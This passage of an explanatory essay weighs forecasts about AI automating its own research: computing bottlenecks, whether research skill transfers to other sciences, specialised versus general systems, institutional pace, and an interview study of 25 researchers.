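Some delays don't depend on how much of the work is automated. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a bigger workforce doesn't shorten them directly. Companies can keep improving a model after its initial training, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training, though nobody knows how far these approaches can go. A theoretical study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Chan's paper summarises, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But there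 are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Whether research skill transfers

Faster AI research improves medicine or engineering only if the resulting systems are good at those fields. Anthropic expects skill in AI research to carry over to other sciences. One reason to think so is that scientists in many fields do similar work, such as designing controlled experiments, writing code to analyse data and noticing when a result looks wrong. A model that learned these skills in AI research might need to learn only the facts and methods of a new field.

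If AI can do research in every field, technology could advance much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar growth model for the whole economy, with a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which in this model gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. If research effort instead grew fivefold every year for a decade, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, an increase that would take more than 300 years at 1.25% a year.

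But a less favourable version of the calculation leaves it unclear whether technology would grow even ten times as fast as now. It also treats research effort as a single quantity, as if an extra AI researcher were equally useful in every field. Chan and colleagues expect progress to be uneven, because AI researchers can test changes to AI quickly, while feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive. They think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

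Other researchers expect or prefer a future of specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that automating AI research would produce a growing range of AI services, each built for a limited task. The research process as a whole would improve itself, but no single system would need every ability or have to pursue its own long-term goals. Microsoft has made specialisation an aim. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, proposed developing superintelligence for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, instead of an unlimited general system.

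In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues argue that human-like generality is a poor goal, partly because people aren't truly general either. They propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to surpass people at any important task. Such a system might be narrow at any moment, but it could become expert in a new field with training.

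How fast superhuman ability spreads therefore depends largely on the time and effort needed to add each field. If an AI research system could build a superhuman chemist in a week and a superhuman lawyer the week after, a collection of specialists would soon cover most of what a general system could do. If each specialist needed years of new data and its own carefully designed evaluator, superhuman ability would spread slowly, even if AI research were very fast. Nobody has measured how the time and effort per field change as AI takes over more of the research.

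Specialisation could make checking easier, because testers have fewer tasks to cover and engineers can restrict each system's access. But even a system as specialised as KataGo, which only plays Go, had a hidden weakness. A collection of services can also fail in ways that tests of the separate services don't cover, for example when one uses another's wrong output as if it were correct.

### Whether institutions set the pace

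Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in their November 2026 article on the missing quadrant, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

Amdahl's law gives one reason. Suppose a new medical device takes two years to design and eight to test, approve, buy and learn to use. If AI reduced the design time to a month, the total would fall from ten years to just over eight. Halving the other eight years would save about twice as much time, but regulators, hospitals and insurers would have to make changes. AI can help write applications and train staff, but people still have to agree on who is responsible when the device fails.

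This argument is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds a model can use it immediately, and for people who don't need permission. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Slow institutions may therefore delay benefits more than harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not think this delay is enough protection. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

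### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described much the same path as *AI 2027*, in which AI first masters coding and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

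Most of the interviewed researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path forward, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven interviewees discussed computing power as a possible limit, and five discussed data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas, but that it would be difficult to tell which were good.

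Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that academics who discussed an intelligence explosion risked being seen as cranks. Sceptics pointed out that companies need to impress investors. People who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, so some of the difference in views may have existed before they worked there.

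The interviews also suggest that gains might spread slowly because companies keep their best models to themselves. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could meaningfully speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. One argued that $100,000 of computing might replace research that costs $1 million in salaries, so a company would gain more by using the model internally. Another thought companies would still sell access because they know far less about other fields than their customers do.

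The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages, which don't come from a representative sample of the profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of the 25 who accepted had published on related subjects or were personally recommended. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the answers, and Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts.

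Some of the suggested milestones have already become less useful. One was an AI that could write 10,000 lines of correct code. OpenAI's checked proof of the matrix result has more than 250,000 lines, though this is little evidence of how well AI does work that is harder to check. Another was an AI that could do tasks that take a person 40 hours. By mid-2026, METR's tests could no longer set an upper limit on the length of tasks the strongest models could complete.

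### Evidence that would favour each view

| View | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Software alone can keep accelerating progress | Progress continues to speed up at a company whose computing power has stopped growing |
| Computing power sets the limit | More AI researchers on the same chips add little, and small experiments predict large training runs poorly |
| Research skill transfers | Further training only on AI research also makes a model better at unfamiliar sciences |
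| Specialised systems lead | Each new field needs its own data, evaluator and long period of development |
| Institutions set the pace | Equally capable AI changes some industries quickly and others slowly, depending on their rules and organisation |

More than one of these forecasts could be right. For example, AI research might accelerate within a few companies while hospitals change slowly, or specialised systems might improve quickly until they run out of computing power.

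A test of whether gains in AI research transfer to other domains would need a comparison model that received the same amount of extra training on something other than AI research. Otherwise, an improvement in chemistry might come from the extra training itself, or from scientific text already in the model's training data. The tasks would also have to include choosing a problem and interpreting unclear results, because a model could do well on textbook questions without being able to do research.

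One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested watching how uneven, or "spiky", AI ability is. If models that are excellent at mathematics remain much worse at creative writing, a weak area may hold back their attempts to improve themselves. The researcher thought smaller gaps would make rapid acceleration more likely. But a benchmark that strong models have nearly maxed out can make a gap look smaller than it is, because their scores have little room to rise.

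Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Economists could then compare periods in which one input grew much faster than the others and estimate how well AI researchers substitute for experiments. Companies already have most of this information, but they publish only parts of it and use different measures.
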